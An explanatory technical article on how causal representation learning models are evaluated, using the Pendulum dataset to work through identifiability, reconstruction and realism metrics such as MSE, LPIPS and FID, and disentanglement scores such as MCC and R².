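# Evaluating causal representation learning models: metrics for reconstruction, disentanglement, causal discovery and counterfactual reasoning

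## What a causal representation learner does and what can be checked

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to turn raw data, such as the pixels of an image, into a small number of causally related variables. Classical causal inference starts with variables that have already been measured, such as a dose or a wage. An image doesn't come with its variables identified, so a model has to find them and work out how they affect each other. A model that did both could answer questions about images that were not in its training data, such as how a scene would have looked if one thing in it had been different.

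Such a model is hard to check because the variables it should find are hidden. Researchers therefore do much of the testing on simulated data, where they wrote the generating program and know the true variables. The running example here is Pendulum, a dataset of about 7,000 small images that *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced to test the model of that name. Each image shows a pendulum, a light source and the pendulum's shadow. Four quantities describe the scene: pendulum angle, light position, shadow length and shadow position. The pendulum angle and light position each cause both shadow quantities, and there are no other causal links, so the causal graph has four arrows.

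### From factors to images and back

The factors are the true underlying variables. A structural causal model describes how they arise, using one equation per factor: zᵢ = mᵢ(parents of zᵢ, εᵢ). The parents are the factor's direct causes, εᵢ is a noise term independent of the other noise terms, and the function mᵢ is the factor's mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, which may contain no loops.

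*Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the Pendulum equations. The pendulum angle and the light position have no parents, so the program draws both at random, the angle between −45 and 45 and the light position between 60 and 145. These two values determine the shadow by geometry. One ray of light passes the top of the pendulum and another passes the bob, and they meet the ground at the two ends of the shadow. Shadow length is the distance between those points, with a minimum of 3, and shadow position is their midpoint.

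A mixing function g then turns the factors into data, x = g(z). For Pendulum, g is the program that draws a 96 × 96 pixel image from four numbers. The learner receives the image but is not given g or, in the hardest version of the problem, any information about z. It trains an encoder, which maps the image to a short list of numbers called codes, and usually a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the codes. In a variational autoencoder, the most common design in this literature, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and evaluators usually take its mean as the representation.

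Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a causal one also models how the codes depend on each other. In CausalVAE, the encoder produces independent noise values, and an extra layer turns these into codes, each a weighted sum of its parents plus its own noise. The weights are learnable, and a non-zero weight represents an arrow in the graph. To edit an image, the user fixes one code, lets the layer recompute that code's children, and decodes the result. Other designs take the graph as given. Komanduri and colleagues supply it to their model and train only the mechanisms, so there is no discovered graph to score.

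### An observation, an intervention and a counterfactual

Suppose a Pendulum image has angle 20 and light position 80. The program multiplies both by π/200 to get radians, so the pendulum hangs 18 degrees from the vertical and the rays meet the ground at 72 degrees. The rays land at 6.43 and 12.46 on the horizontal axis, which gives a shadow length of 6.03 and a shadow position of 9.44. Together, the angle, light position, shadow length and shadow position are an observation, because nobody intervened on any of them.

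An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Suppose the experimenter fixes the angle at 0 for every image. The light still varies, so the outcome is a distribution, with shadow positions from about 5.6 to 15.1 and lengths from 3 to about 8.5. If the experimenter instead sets shadow length, which is an effect, to 5, then angle, light position and shadow position keep their original distributions, because no arrow runs from shadow length to any of them. Selecting the images whose shadows already have length 5 would give different distributions, because only certain combinations of angle and light produce that length.

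Fixing a factor at a constant value is a hard intervention. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, distinguish it from two looser kinds. A perfect intervention also removes the factor's dependence on its parents but may leave its value random, while a soft intervention only changes how the factor depends on its parents. Some guarantees discussed below hold only for perfect interventions.

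A counterfactual concerns one particular case: how would *this* image have looked had the pendulum hung straight down? The standard procedure has three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the noise behind the observed case. Here that means reading off the light position, 80.
2. Action: set the angle to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same noise. The shadow length becomes 3.25 and the position 8.05, and the program redraws the scene.

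The answer is a single image. Abduction is unusually easy in Pendulum because the shadow equations contain no noise. If uneven ground had added 0.5 to the shadow's length in this one case, the model would have to recover that 0.5 through abduction and include it in the counterfactual length, giving 3.75. If the model drew fresh noise instead, its output would answer the question about the population.

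### How close the codes have to come

Requiring codes to equal factors would be too strict, because an image doesn't determine whether the angle is in degrees or radians, or whether it comes first or second in the list. Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them up to a stated set of harmless changes, called the equivalence class. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this using the map h from factors to codes, which applies the mixing function g and then the encoder f. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class if h belongs to that class.

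Three classes are common. The table applies one member of each class to two Pendulum factors, the angle a = 20 and the light position l = 80.

| Equivalence class | Example of the two codes | Values | Content of a single code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | 2l, −a/2 | 160, −10 | One factor, in other units |
| Elementwise nonlinear change | ln l, e^(a/20) | 4.38, 2.72 | One factor, on a bent scale |
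| Invertible linear mixing | a + l, a − l | 100, −60 | A blend of both factors |

The codes in the last row lose no information, since half their sum is the angle and half their difference is the light position. But adding 10 to the first code alone moves both the angle and the light position by 5, so the codes are entangled. Whether such codes count as a success depends on what the method guarantees. Reordering and rescaling is the strictest of the three classes and is contained in both of the others; *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) likewise treats it as a stronger form of elementwise recovery.

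When factors cause one another, the definition must also include the graph. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) allow the codes to be reordered, provided that the graph's arrows move with them, and allow each code to undergo its own smooth invertible change. They proved that interventional data cannot narrow this class of equivalent solutions any further, because every intervention on the true factors has an equally sparse counterpart on the equivalent codes that produces the same images. The scale of a code therefore stays arbitrary, so a model cannot predict the outcome of an intervention in the factor's own units. However, the strength of each causal influence, which they measure as a divergence between distributions, is the same in every equivalent solution.

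Many guarantees are weaker. Block-level identifiability guarantees only that a group of codes matches a group of factors, and *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes it as often more realistic. For Pendulum, two codes might together determine the two shadow quantities without either code matching one of them. The guarantee can also vary from factor to factor. In a three-factor simulation in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), two codes matched their factors one to one, and the third was a function of its factor and that factor's parent. The theorem predicted this, so a metric that gave the third code a lower score would penalise a correct result.

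### Why images alone do not suffice

Suppose two independent factors each follow a standard normal distribution, so that their scatter plot is a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same, but each new coordinate is an equal blend of both factors. A decoder can undo the rotation before it generates an image, so a model with the blended codes produces the same images with the same frequencies, and more data will not help distinguish the two models. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and proves that the problem affects every model of this type whose assumed distribution of codes does not depend on another observed variable.

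Independence alone cannot identify the true factors, even when they are not Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent factors with a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps that leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect something similar for dependent ones. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces the underlying idea to a construction that Darmois published in 1952, which takes any two variables and builds from them a new variable that is independent of the first.

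Causal links between factors allow further errors. Suppose the second factor equals the first plus some noise. A model could then return the first factor and the noise, with a graph that has no arrows, and fit the images as well as the true factors and graph do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, the study of how to separate mixed independent signals.

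These are worst-case results, and a method could still work on particular datasets, but the experimental evidence is discouraging. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 unsupervised models on seven datasets and found that random seeds and tuning seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to identify the good models without true factor values. On Pendulum, Yang and colleagues measured the statistical dependence between codes and labels on a scale of 0 to 100. CausalVAE scored 95.1, and a version without labels or the final causal layer scored 21.2. A rival model with labels but no causal layer scored 93.8, so the labels probably account for most of the gap between the two CausalVAE versions.

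Labels can help identify the factors. CausalVAE trains on the true values of all four factors for each image, which are hard to obtain outside a simulator. The method of Khemakhem and colleagues needs only an additional observed variable, such as a class label or a time index, that changes the distribution of the factors enough. Their basic result guarantees recovery of transformed factors only up to an invertible linear mixing, which reduces to a reordering under further conditions.

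Interventions are another. For two factors, von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that one undisturbed dataset and one perfect intervention on each factor are enough, even if the learner isn't told which factor each intervention targeted. For more factors, their proof uses two different perfect interventions on each. Both results depend on technical conditions, including an invertible mixing function. The researchers tested the two-factor case on 50 simulated processes, fitting a separate model for each candidate graph and choice of targets. The correctly specified model fit held-out data best in most cases, and it was the only one that came close to recovering the factors. So with interventional data, a good fit can be evidence about the representation.

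### The four directions of evaluation

*Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data* (Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, 2026) divides the evaluation of these models into four areas: reconstruction, disentanglement, causal discovery and counterfactual reasoning. These areas differ considerably in the ground truth they need.

**Reconstruction** is how closely the decoder's output matches the input image. The input image is the ground truth, so reconstruction can be checked on any dataset, including photographs.

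**Disentanglement** is the degree to which separate codes carry separate factors. Scoring it requires the true value of every factor for every test image. A simulator can record these values, but people have to annotate photographs.

**Causal discovery** is the recovery of the graph. Checking it requires one true graph for the whole dataset and a matching of codes to factors, since an arrow between two codes is meaningless until we know which factors they represent. In simulated data, the true graph is known because it was written into the program. For photographs, someone has to assert the graph from background knowledge and may be wrong.

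**Counterfactual reasoning** means producing the right image for a given case and a given edit. Checking it requires the most information, because the evaluator needs the true counterfactual image, and computing that takes the mechanisms, the noise of that case and the mixing function. Knowing the graph and the result of every experiment is not enough. For example, let X be a fair coin, and let Y depend on X and a hidden fair coin. In one model, Y always equals the hidden coin. In another, Y equals the hidden coin when X is 0 and its opposite when X is 1. In both models, Y equals 1 half the time, whichever value an experimenter gives X. But suppose that X = 0 and Y = 0 in a particular case. If X had been 1, Y would have been 0 under the first model and 1 under the second.

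*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) works through a two-variable case of this kind. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) restates the general rule that, without further assumptions, observational data generally cannot answer interventional questions, and observational and interventional data together generally cannot answer counterfactual ones. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) derives the corollary for images that the observational distribution almost never determines a counterfactual distribution uniquely. An evaluator with a simulator can apply the same edit to the generating equations and compare the resulting image with the model's. Without a simulator, evaluators rely on partial checks, such as whether the edit took effect and whether the result looks realistic, and a wrong counterfactual can pass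 both.

A model can succeed in one direction and fail in another because each depends on a different part of the model. A decoder can rebuild images perfectly from entangled codes, and a model whose codes match every factor can still have learned a wrong graph or wrong mechanisms. On Pendulum, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed found that CausalVAE beat a conditional variational autoencoder on three of four disentanglement scores but rebuilt the images with about eleven times the average error (0.135 against 0.012).

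## Reconstruction and image realism

Reconstruction scores measure how far the decoder's output is from the input image. Some compare the two images pixel by pixel, and LPIPS compares them using a trained network. Realism scores compare whole sets of images. Evaluators use realism scores mainly on edited images, for which the correct output is often unknown.

### Pixel error

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are the most common reconstruction scores, according to Sadeghi and Abd Almageed. For an image with N pixel values xᵢ and a reconstruction with values x̂ᵢ:

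MAE = (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ|

MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are both zero for a perfect copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, so do both errors, and some studies report 1 − MAE so that higher is better. Squaring shrinks small errors far more than large ones, so for the same total absolute error, MSE is lower when the error is spread faintly across the image than when it is concentrated in a few pixels, while MAE is the same in both cases.

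Neither accounts for what a pixel depicts. A Pendulum image has 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels. Suppose the image is greyscale and the shadow is a black bar, 30 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, on a white background. The shadow then covers 60 pixels, or 0.65% of the image. Four faulty reconstructions would score as follows.

| Reconstruction | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow missing, all else exact | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
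| Shadow in the wrong place, all else exact | 0.0130 | 0.0130 |
| All objects correct, every pixel off by 0.02 | 0.0200 | 0.0004 |
| All objects correct, every pixel off by 0.1 | 0.1000 | 0.0100 |

The image without a shadow has the lowest MAE of the four images, although it lacks two of the four factors. Its error is about half the 0.012 that Sadeghi and Abd Almageed measured for the conditional variational autoencoder. The slightly faded image has the lowest MSE, but the image without a shadow still has a lower MSE than the more heavily faded image, which shows every factor correctly.

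Both scores also penalize a missing shadow less than a misplaced one, because a misplaced shadow is wrong in two places. Suppose that during training the model can't tell exactly where the shadow falls, and a pixel has a 30% chance of being in it. The expected squared error is lowest if the decoder paints that pixel light grey, so training on squared error tends to smear an uncertain shadow. The expected absolute error is lowest if the decoder leaves the pixel white, so training on absolute error tends to erase the shadow. An evaluator with a simulator can catch both faults by also reporting the error over the shadow's own pixels, where a missing shadow scores 1, the worst possible value.

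### LPIPS

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) also objected to pixel error in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, because it treats pixels as independent. Blurring an image therefore barely changes the error, even though people notice the blur at once. The paper instead proposes learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), which measures the distance between images in the features of a trained network.

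1. Feed both images to an image network such as AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet.
2. At several layers, take the list of feature values at each position and scale it to unit length.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each feature by a weight, then square and sum.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

With φₗ(x)ᵢⱼ for the scaled features of layer l at position (i, j), wₗ for the weights and Hₗ × Wₗ for the size of the layer, this gives:

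LPIPS(x, x̂) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ᵢⱼ − φₗ(x̂)ᵢⱼ)‖²

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature, and lower scores are better. To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64 × 64 patch of a photograph with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer. Random guessing would agree with their answers 50% of the time, and human judges agreed 73.9% of the time. Squared pixel distance reached 63.2% agreement, and the three classification networks reached between 67.0% and 68.9% before the weights were fitted to human choices. Fitting them added about one percentage point on the outputs of real image-processing algorithms. Untrained networks with random weights did little better than pixel distance, so the advantage comes mostly from training the networks.

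That is good evidence that LPIPS penalises a blurred pendulum more sensibly than pixel error does, but little evidence about how it treats a sharp shadow of the wrong length. The distortions were mostly of kinds such as noise, blur, compression and colour shifts, and the researchers chose small patches partly to keep the judgments on low-level similarity. LPIPS also averages over positions, which dilutes the effect of a small object much as pixel error does. However, features in the deeper layers cover larger regions, so a missing shadow will alter more of them.

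### Scores for sets of images

The three usual realism scores all depend on Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

**Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It takes 2,048 feature values per image from the network's last pooling layer and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, once for the real images (r) and once for the generated ones (g):

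FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of celebrities, FID rose steadily.

**Kernel Inception Distance (KID)** uses the same features without summarising each set as a Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, defined the similarity of two feature lists a and b as k(a, b) = (a·b/2048 + 1)³. Then:

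KID = mean k(real, real) + mean k(generated, generated) − 2 × mean k(real, generated)

The first two means leave out each image's comparison with itself. Lower values are again better. Because of the cube, KID compares the skewness of the features as well as their means and covariances.

**Inception Score (IS)**, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced, uses the classifier's label probabilities p(y|x) for each generated image x and their average p(y) over all generated images:

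IS = exp(meanₓ KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y|x) log(p(y|x)/p(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal. IS ranges from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better. A generator scores 10 if its images are spread evenly across ten classes and each image clearly belongs to one class. The formula doesn't use real images, so a model can score well even if its images don't resemble the training data.

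None of the three scores compares an output with its own input. If a decoder returned a perfect copy of a different test image for each input, using every test image once, FID would be zero even though every reconstruction was wrong.

FID can also be zero when the sets differ. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of features that follow a standard normal distribution in one set and a uniform distribution between −√3 and √3 in the other. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is zero. KID would also be zero, since both distributions have zero skewness.

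### The effect of sample size

FID has a bias that shrinks only slowly as the sample grows. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the true distance should be about zero. With 10,000 images FID was still about 8.1 and falling, whereas KID was essentially zero with 2,000. Using the same sample size for every model does not fully solve the problem, because the bias can differ between models. In one constructed example with 2,048 features, FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. Repeated estimates varied very little, so a small error bar doesn't show that FID is close to its true value.

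Test sets in causal representation learning are often much smaller. Pendulum has about 7,000 images, so a test set of one fifth would have about 1,400. *MIND* (2026) notes that the covariance estimate is rank-deficient when there are no more images than features, which means that some directions in feature space show no variation. KID is safer at this size.

### Simple synthetic images

KID still depends on Inception's features, which were learned from ImageNet photographs, and a drawing of a pendulum looks nothing like those. The effects of this mismatch are clearest for IS. Bińkowski and colleagues trained eight image generators on photographs of bedrooms, and all eight scored higher than real bedroom photographs (2.40 to 3.46, against 2.36). The model with the highest IS had an FID of 122, compared with 32 for the best model.

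Pendulum is probably a worse case. Every correct image shows the same kind of scene, so the classifier should give them all similar label probabilities, and a perfect model would score close to 1. Defects that make these probabilities vary between images would raise the score. This may be why the model with the worst FID and KID had the best IS among the three that Sadeghi and Abd Almageed tested on Pendulum.

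FID and KID at least compare generated images with real ones, but the features they use may not capture the factors that matter. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) points out that ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, and all four Pendulum factors concern shape and position. *Prediction of Scene Plausibility* (2022) tested relations between objects more directly by computing FID between sets of 4,300 plausible and implausible scenes, and the scores did not separate the two kinds. A shadow on the wrong side of the pendulum is a similar error, so a low FID is weak evidence that a model has learned how light and shadow are related.

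Changing the network only partly helps. For handwritten digits, Bińkowski and colleagues replaced Inception with a small digit classifier. An evaluator could do something similar for Pendulum, but the scores would not be comparable with those from other studies. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that how well FID tracks image quality depends on the dataset of real images, even when they used features from DINOv2, a newer general-purpose network, or a KID-style distance.

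### Why good reconstruction does not certify the codes

Suppose a model did rebuild every image perfectly. Its codes could still be entangled. Let f be the encoder and d the decoder, and let r be any invertible map on the codes. Build a second model with the encoder r∘f, which applies f and then r, and the decoder d∘r⁻¹, which undoes r and then applies d. Its reconstruction of an image x is:

d(r⁻¹(r(f(x)))) = d(f(x))

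This is identical to the first model's reconstruction, so the two models have the same MAE, MSE, LPIPS, FID, KID and IS on any set of reconstructions, no matter how much r mixes the codes.

A rotation makes this concrete. Suppose that the first model's codes are the pendulum angle a and the light position l, and that r rotates them by about 37 degrees:

c₁ = 0.8a − 0.6l

c₂ = 0.6a + 0.8l

For the image with a = 20 and l = 80, the new codes are −32 and 76. The new decoder recovers the angle as 0.8 × (−32) + 0.6 × 76 = 20 and the light position as −0.6 × (−32) + 0.8 × 76 = 80, then draws the same picture as before. The difference appears only when someone edits a code. Adding 10 to c₁ changes the angle to 28 and the light position to 74, so a user who took c₁ for the angle would also move the light and get a different shadow from the one that changing only the angle would produce.

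The second decoder is no harder to build than the first. If a decoder begins with a linear layer, changing that layer's weights can absorb the rotation. The function r can also be nonlinear, provided the networks are flexible enough to represent it. Li and colleagues similarly point out that a video model can predict the next frame accurately from entangled codes when factors affect each other within a frame.

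Good reconstruction can count as evidence about the codes when the decoder is restricted, but only if a proof shows that the restriction rules out the entangled alternatives. Some methods, for example, require the image to be a sum of parts, each generated from its own group of codes. Most rotations that mix codes across groups would break that form.

Pendulum also allows a simpler failure, in which a model reconstructs the image perfectly without any code for shadow length or shadow position. The pendulum angle and light position determine the shadow exactly, so two codes are enough to rebuild the whole image.

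### Why reconstruction is still worth measuring

Perfect reconstruction shows that the codes keep all the visible information in the image, because the decoder would produce the same output for two different images with the same codes. It leaves open only how the codes arrange that information.

Reconstruction matters in practice because the same decoder produces the counterfactual images. A decoder that cannot draw the shadow in the original image is unlikely to draw the changed shadow after an edit. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed treat reconstruction as a prerequisite for reliable counterfactuals, though not a guarantee of them. The same distances are used later to check edits that should change nothing. Moving the example shadow above to a new place should change the image by an MAE of 0.013. CausalVAE's average reconstruction error on Pendulum was 0.135, about ten times as much, so the decoder's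 ordinary errors could easily hide the effect of the edit.

A high reconstruction error doesn't show which part of the model is at fault. If a shadow is missing from the output, for example, the encoder may have discarded it, or the codes may contain it and the decoder may have failed to draw it. Only comparing the codes with the true factors can distinguish these cases.

For some methods that comparison is the only option, because they train an encoder without a decoder. In contrastive learning, for example, the encoder learns to give similar codes to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar codes to different images. It produces no output image, so MAE, MSE and LPIPS do not apply. Such methods can still recover factors well. On CausalVerse, a simulated benchmark, Li and colleagues kept the causal constraint fixed and varied the training task. The average correlation between factors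 and their matched codes, where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 on images and 0.36 on video for contrastive training, against 0.48 and 0.25 for ordinary reconstruction. No other task they tried did better, so requiring a reconstruction score would have excluded the best encoder in both settings.

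## Mean correlation coefficient and R²

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R² both compare the true factors of the test images with the codes the encoder produces for them. MCC pairs each factor with a single code and measures how closely the two vary together. R² measures how well a regression can predict the factors from the codes, usually using all the codes at once.

### How to compute MCC

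1. Correlate every factor with every code. The Pearson correlation of two variables is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it runs from −1 to 1.
2. Take absolute values, then pair each factor with a different code so that the correlations of the chosen pairs have the largest possible sum.
3. Average the correlations of those pairs.

With d factors, and Cᵢⱼ for the correlation between factor i and code j, this gives:

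MCC = (1/d) max_π Σᵢ |C_{i,π(i)}|

Here π(i) is the code paired with factor i. Matching the most correlated factor and code first can miss the best overall pairing. Suppose the pendulum angle has a correlation of 0.7 with code 1 and 0.6 with code 2, while the light position has 0.6 with code 1 and 0.1 with code 2. That method pairs the angle with code 1 and leaves the light position with code 2, for an average of 0.4. The other pairing averages 0.6, so the MCC is 0.6. Trying every pairing soon becomes impossible as the number of factors grows (for 57 factors, the number of pairings has 77 digits), but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

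If a model has more codes than there are factors, the leftover codes don't count toward the score. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) call this version over-complete MCC in the *CausalVerse* benchmark paper, and use it because the true number of factors is usually unknown in practice.

MCC uses absolute correlations, so a code that equals minus the angle scores as well as the angle itself. The pairing step makes the order of the codes irrelevant, and correlation ignores units and offsets. A Pearson MCC of 1 therefore means that every factor has its own code, which equals the factor apart from sign, scale and offset.

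### Origins in independent component analysis

MCC comes from nonlinear independent component analysis, in which the mixing function is nonlinear and unknown. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces it to a 2016 paper by Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) also credits later work by Khemakhem and colleagues.

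In the older linear problem, both the mixing and its learned inverse are matrices, and the Amari distance measures how far their product is from one that only reorders and rescales the signals. A nonlinear mixing has no single matrix to multiply, but its true and recovered signals can still be correlated. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) extended the Amari distance to nonlinear mixing by comparing the Jacobians at each point. This requires access to the true mixing function, whereas MCC requires only the factor values.

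The original Pearson form is still in use. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports it alongside the Amari distance and adds a version that computes MCC separately in each domain, or data source, and averages the results. This prevents differences between domains from inflating the score. For example, if the average light position differs greatly between two sources, a code that only identifies the source will correlate with light position in the pooled data, even though it carries no information about light position within either source.

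### Pearson, Spearman and nonlinear variants

Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so it is lower for a code that represents one factor nonlinearly. If the program draws the pendulum angle a and the light position l uniformly from their ranges, the earlier codes e^(a/20) and ln l have correlations of about 0.88 and 0.99 with their respective factors, and the Pearson MCC is 0.94. The codes are not entangled, so the MCC is 0.06 below 1 only because they are nonlinear.

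The Spearman variant replaces each value with its rank before correlating. A smooth invertible function of one variable either always rises or always falls, so it preserves or reverses the ranks, and both Pendulum codes score 1. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) uses Spearman because it tolerates such functions. The paper also multiplies MCC by 100, so a score of 93 there is 0.93 elsewhere.

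A third approach fits the curve explicitly. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) pairs codes and factors by linear correlation and splits the data in half. For each pair, it then trains a small neural network on one half to undo the nonlinearity, and measures the correlation on the other half. Because the pairing relies on linear correlation, a strongly curved relationship could lead to the wrong pair. Another option, which Joshi and colleagues test, is the randomised dependence coefficient, which applies random nonlinear functions to both variables and looks for the combinations that correlate most strongly.

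### R² with different probes and different codes

For R², the evaluator trains a regression, or probe, to predict a factor z from the codes, usually on one part of the data, and scores the predictions p on the rest:

R² = 1 − Σ(z − p)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

The sums run over the test images, and z̄ is the factor's mean. Evaluators usually average R² over the factors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than guessing the mean. A probe can do worse than guessing the mean on new data, so R² can be negative. Chen and colleagues recorded −6.77 for a method they had trained with incorrect scene labels.

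A linear probe predicts the factor as a weighted sum of the codes plus a constant. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can also fit curved relationships. From the code e^(a/20) alone, a linear probe predicts the angle a with an R² of 0.77, while a flexible enough nonlinear probe reaches 1.

A nonlinear probe makes a high R² easier to reach, because a sufficiently powerful one can undo any invertible scrambling of the factors. It could even reach an R² close to 1 on the raw pixels of Pendulum, since each image shows where everything is. When the probe is nonlinear and reads the whole code, R² therefore measures whether the code contains the information, but shows almost nothing about how it is arranged. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly calls R² a measure of predictability rather than of identifiability.

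The evaluator can also restrict the probe to a block of codes. If codes 3 and 4 together are supposed to capture the two shadow quantities, the probe predicts those quantities from these two codes only. Chen and colleagues take a block R² of 1 to indicate perfect recovery of the block, but a block that encoded every factor would also score 1. To rule this out, the evaluator can try to predict the other factors from the same block, which should fail if the factors are independent.

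MCC and R² are on different scales. If each code is a noisy copy of one factor with a correlation of 0.9, and the noise in different codes is unrelated, the MCC is 0.9 but the linear R² is 0.81. MCC is more fairly compared with R, the square root of R². When the evaluator fits and scores a linear probe on the same data, R can't be smaller than the correlation with the best single code, so MCC is at most the average R. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* states this bound correctly but adds that R is at most R². That inequality should be reversed, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger.

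### A worked example with three factors

Let Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ be independent factors with variance 1, and suppose that a model returns these codes:

c₁ = Z₁

c₂ = Z₂ + 0.5 Z₃

c₃ = 0.5 Z₂ + Z₃

The first code is perfect and the other two are mixtures. The variance of c₂ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its correlation with Z₂ is 1/√1.25 = 0.894, and its correlation with Z₃ is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.447. The values for c₃ are the same with the factors swapped. The best matching pairs each factor with the code of the same number:

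MCC = (1 + 0.894 + 0.894)/3 = 0.93

A linear probe with access to all three codes can reverse the mixing exactly:

Z₂ = (4/3)(c₂ − 0.5 c₃)

Z₃ = (4/3)(c₃ − 0.5 c₂)

The linear R² is therefore 1 for every factor. Restricting the probe shows where the mixing is.

| Codes available to the linear probe | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c₂ and c₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
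| c₂ only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The middle row shows perfect block recovery because c₂ and c₃ together contain all of Z₂ and Z₃ and nothing of Z₁. The last row shows that c₂ alone is a mixture of Z₂ and Z₃.

The codes would be poor controls despite their MCC of 0.93, because raising c₂ by 1 while holding the other codes fixed raises Z₂ by 1.33 and lowers Z₃ by 0.67. The two bent Pendulum codes have almost the same MCC, 0.94, although neither mixes factors. Spearman correlation distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 for the Pendulum codes and, if the three factors are normally distributed, 0.92 for the mixture.

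Joshi and colleagues derive a general formula for this kind of mixture. If the mixing weight is e instead of 0.5 and the factors are independent, the formula becomes MCC = (1 + 2/√(1 + e²))/3. As e approaches 1, c₂ and c₃ become almost identical, but the MCC falls only to 0.80. It stays this high because one code is still perfect and an equal mixture of two factors has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The mixing would be even harder to detect from the MCC if there were more unmixed factors. With eight perfect codes and the original mixed pair, the MCC would be 0.98.

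The calculation shows that codes of this form can reach the maximum MCC of 1 only if the mixed factors are perfectly correlated with each other. This contradicts Yao and colleagues, who say that such codes do reach 1. Correlation between factors does raise the score, a problem that a later section discusses.

### Matching the score to the guarantee

A theorem promises recovery up to an equivalence class, and a suitable score should reach 1 for every member of that class.

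| What the theorem promises | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Pearson MCC |
| Elementwise nonlinear change | Spearman or nonlinear MCC |
| Invertible linear mixing | R² with a linear probe on the whole code |
| Recovery of blocks | R² with a nonlinear probe, from each code block to its own factors |

The first three rows largely follow Joshi and colleagues, who add that linear R² is 1 for both a linear mixture and a mere reordering and rescaling. A high linear R² is therefore no evidence for the stricter guarantee.

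The opposite error is to use MCC to test a theorem that guarantees recovery only up to linear mixing. Suppose two independent factors have equal variance and the theorem leaves their rotation undetermined. If a model returns the factors rotated by an angle θ, its MCC is the larger of |cos θ| and |sin θ|. One training run might end at 10 degrees and score 0.98, and another at 45 degrees and score 0.71. Both runs recover everything the theorem guarantees, and their scores differ only because of the rotation. The rotated Pendulum codes from the previous section, which rebuild every image perfectly, have an MCC of about 0.80 and a linear R² of 1 for the angle and the light position.

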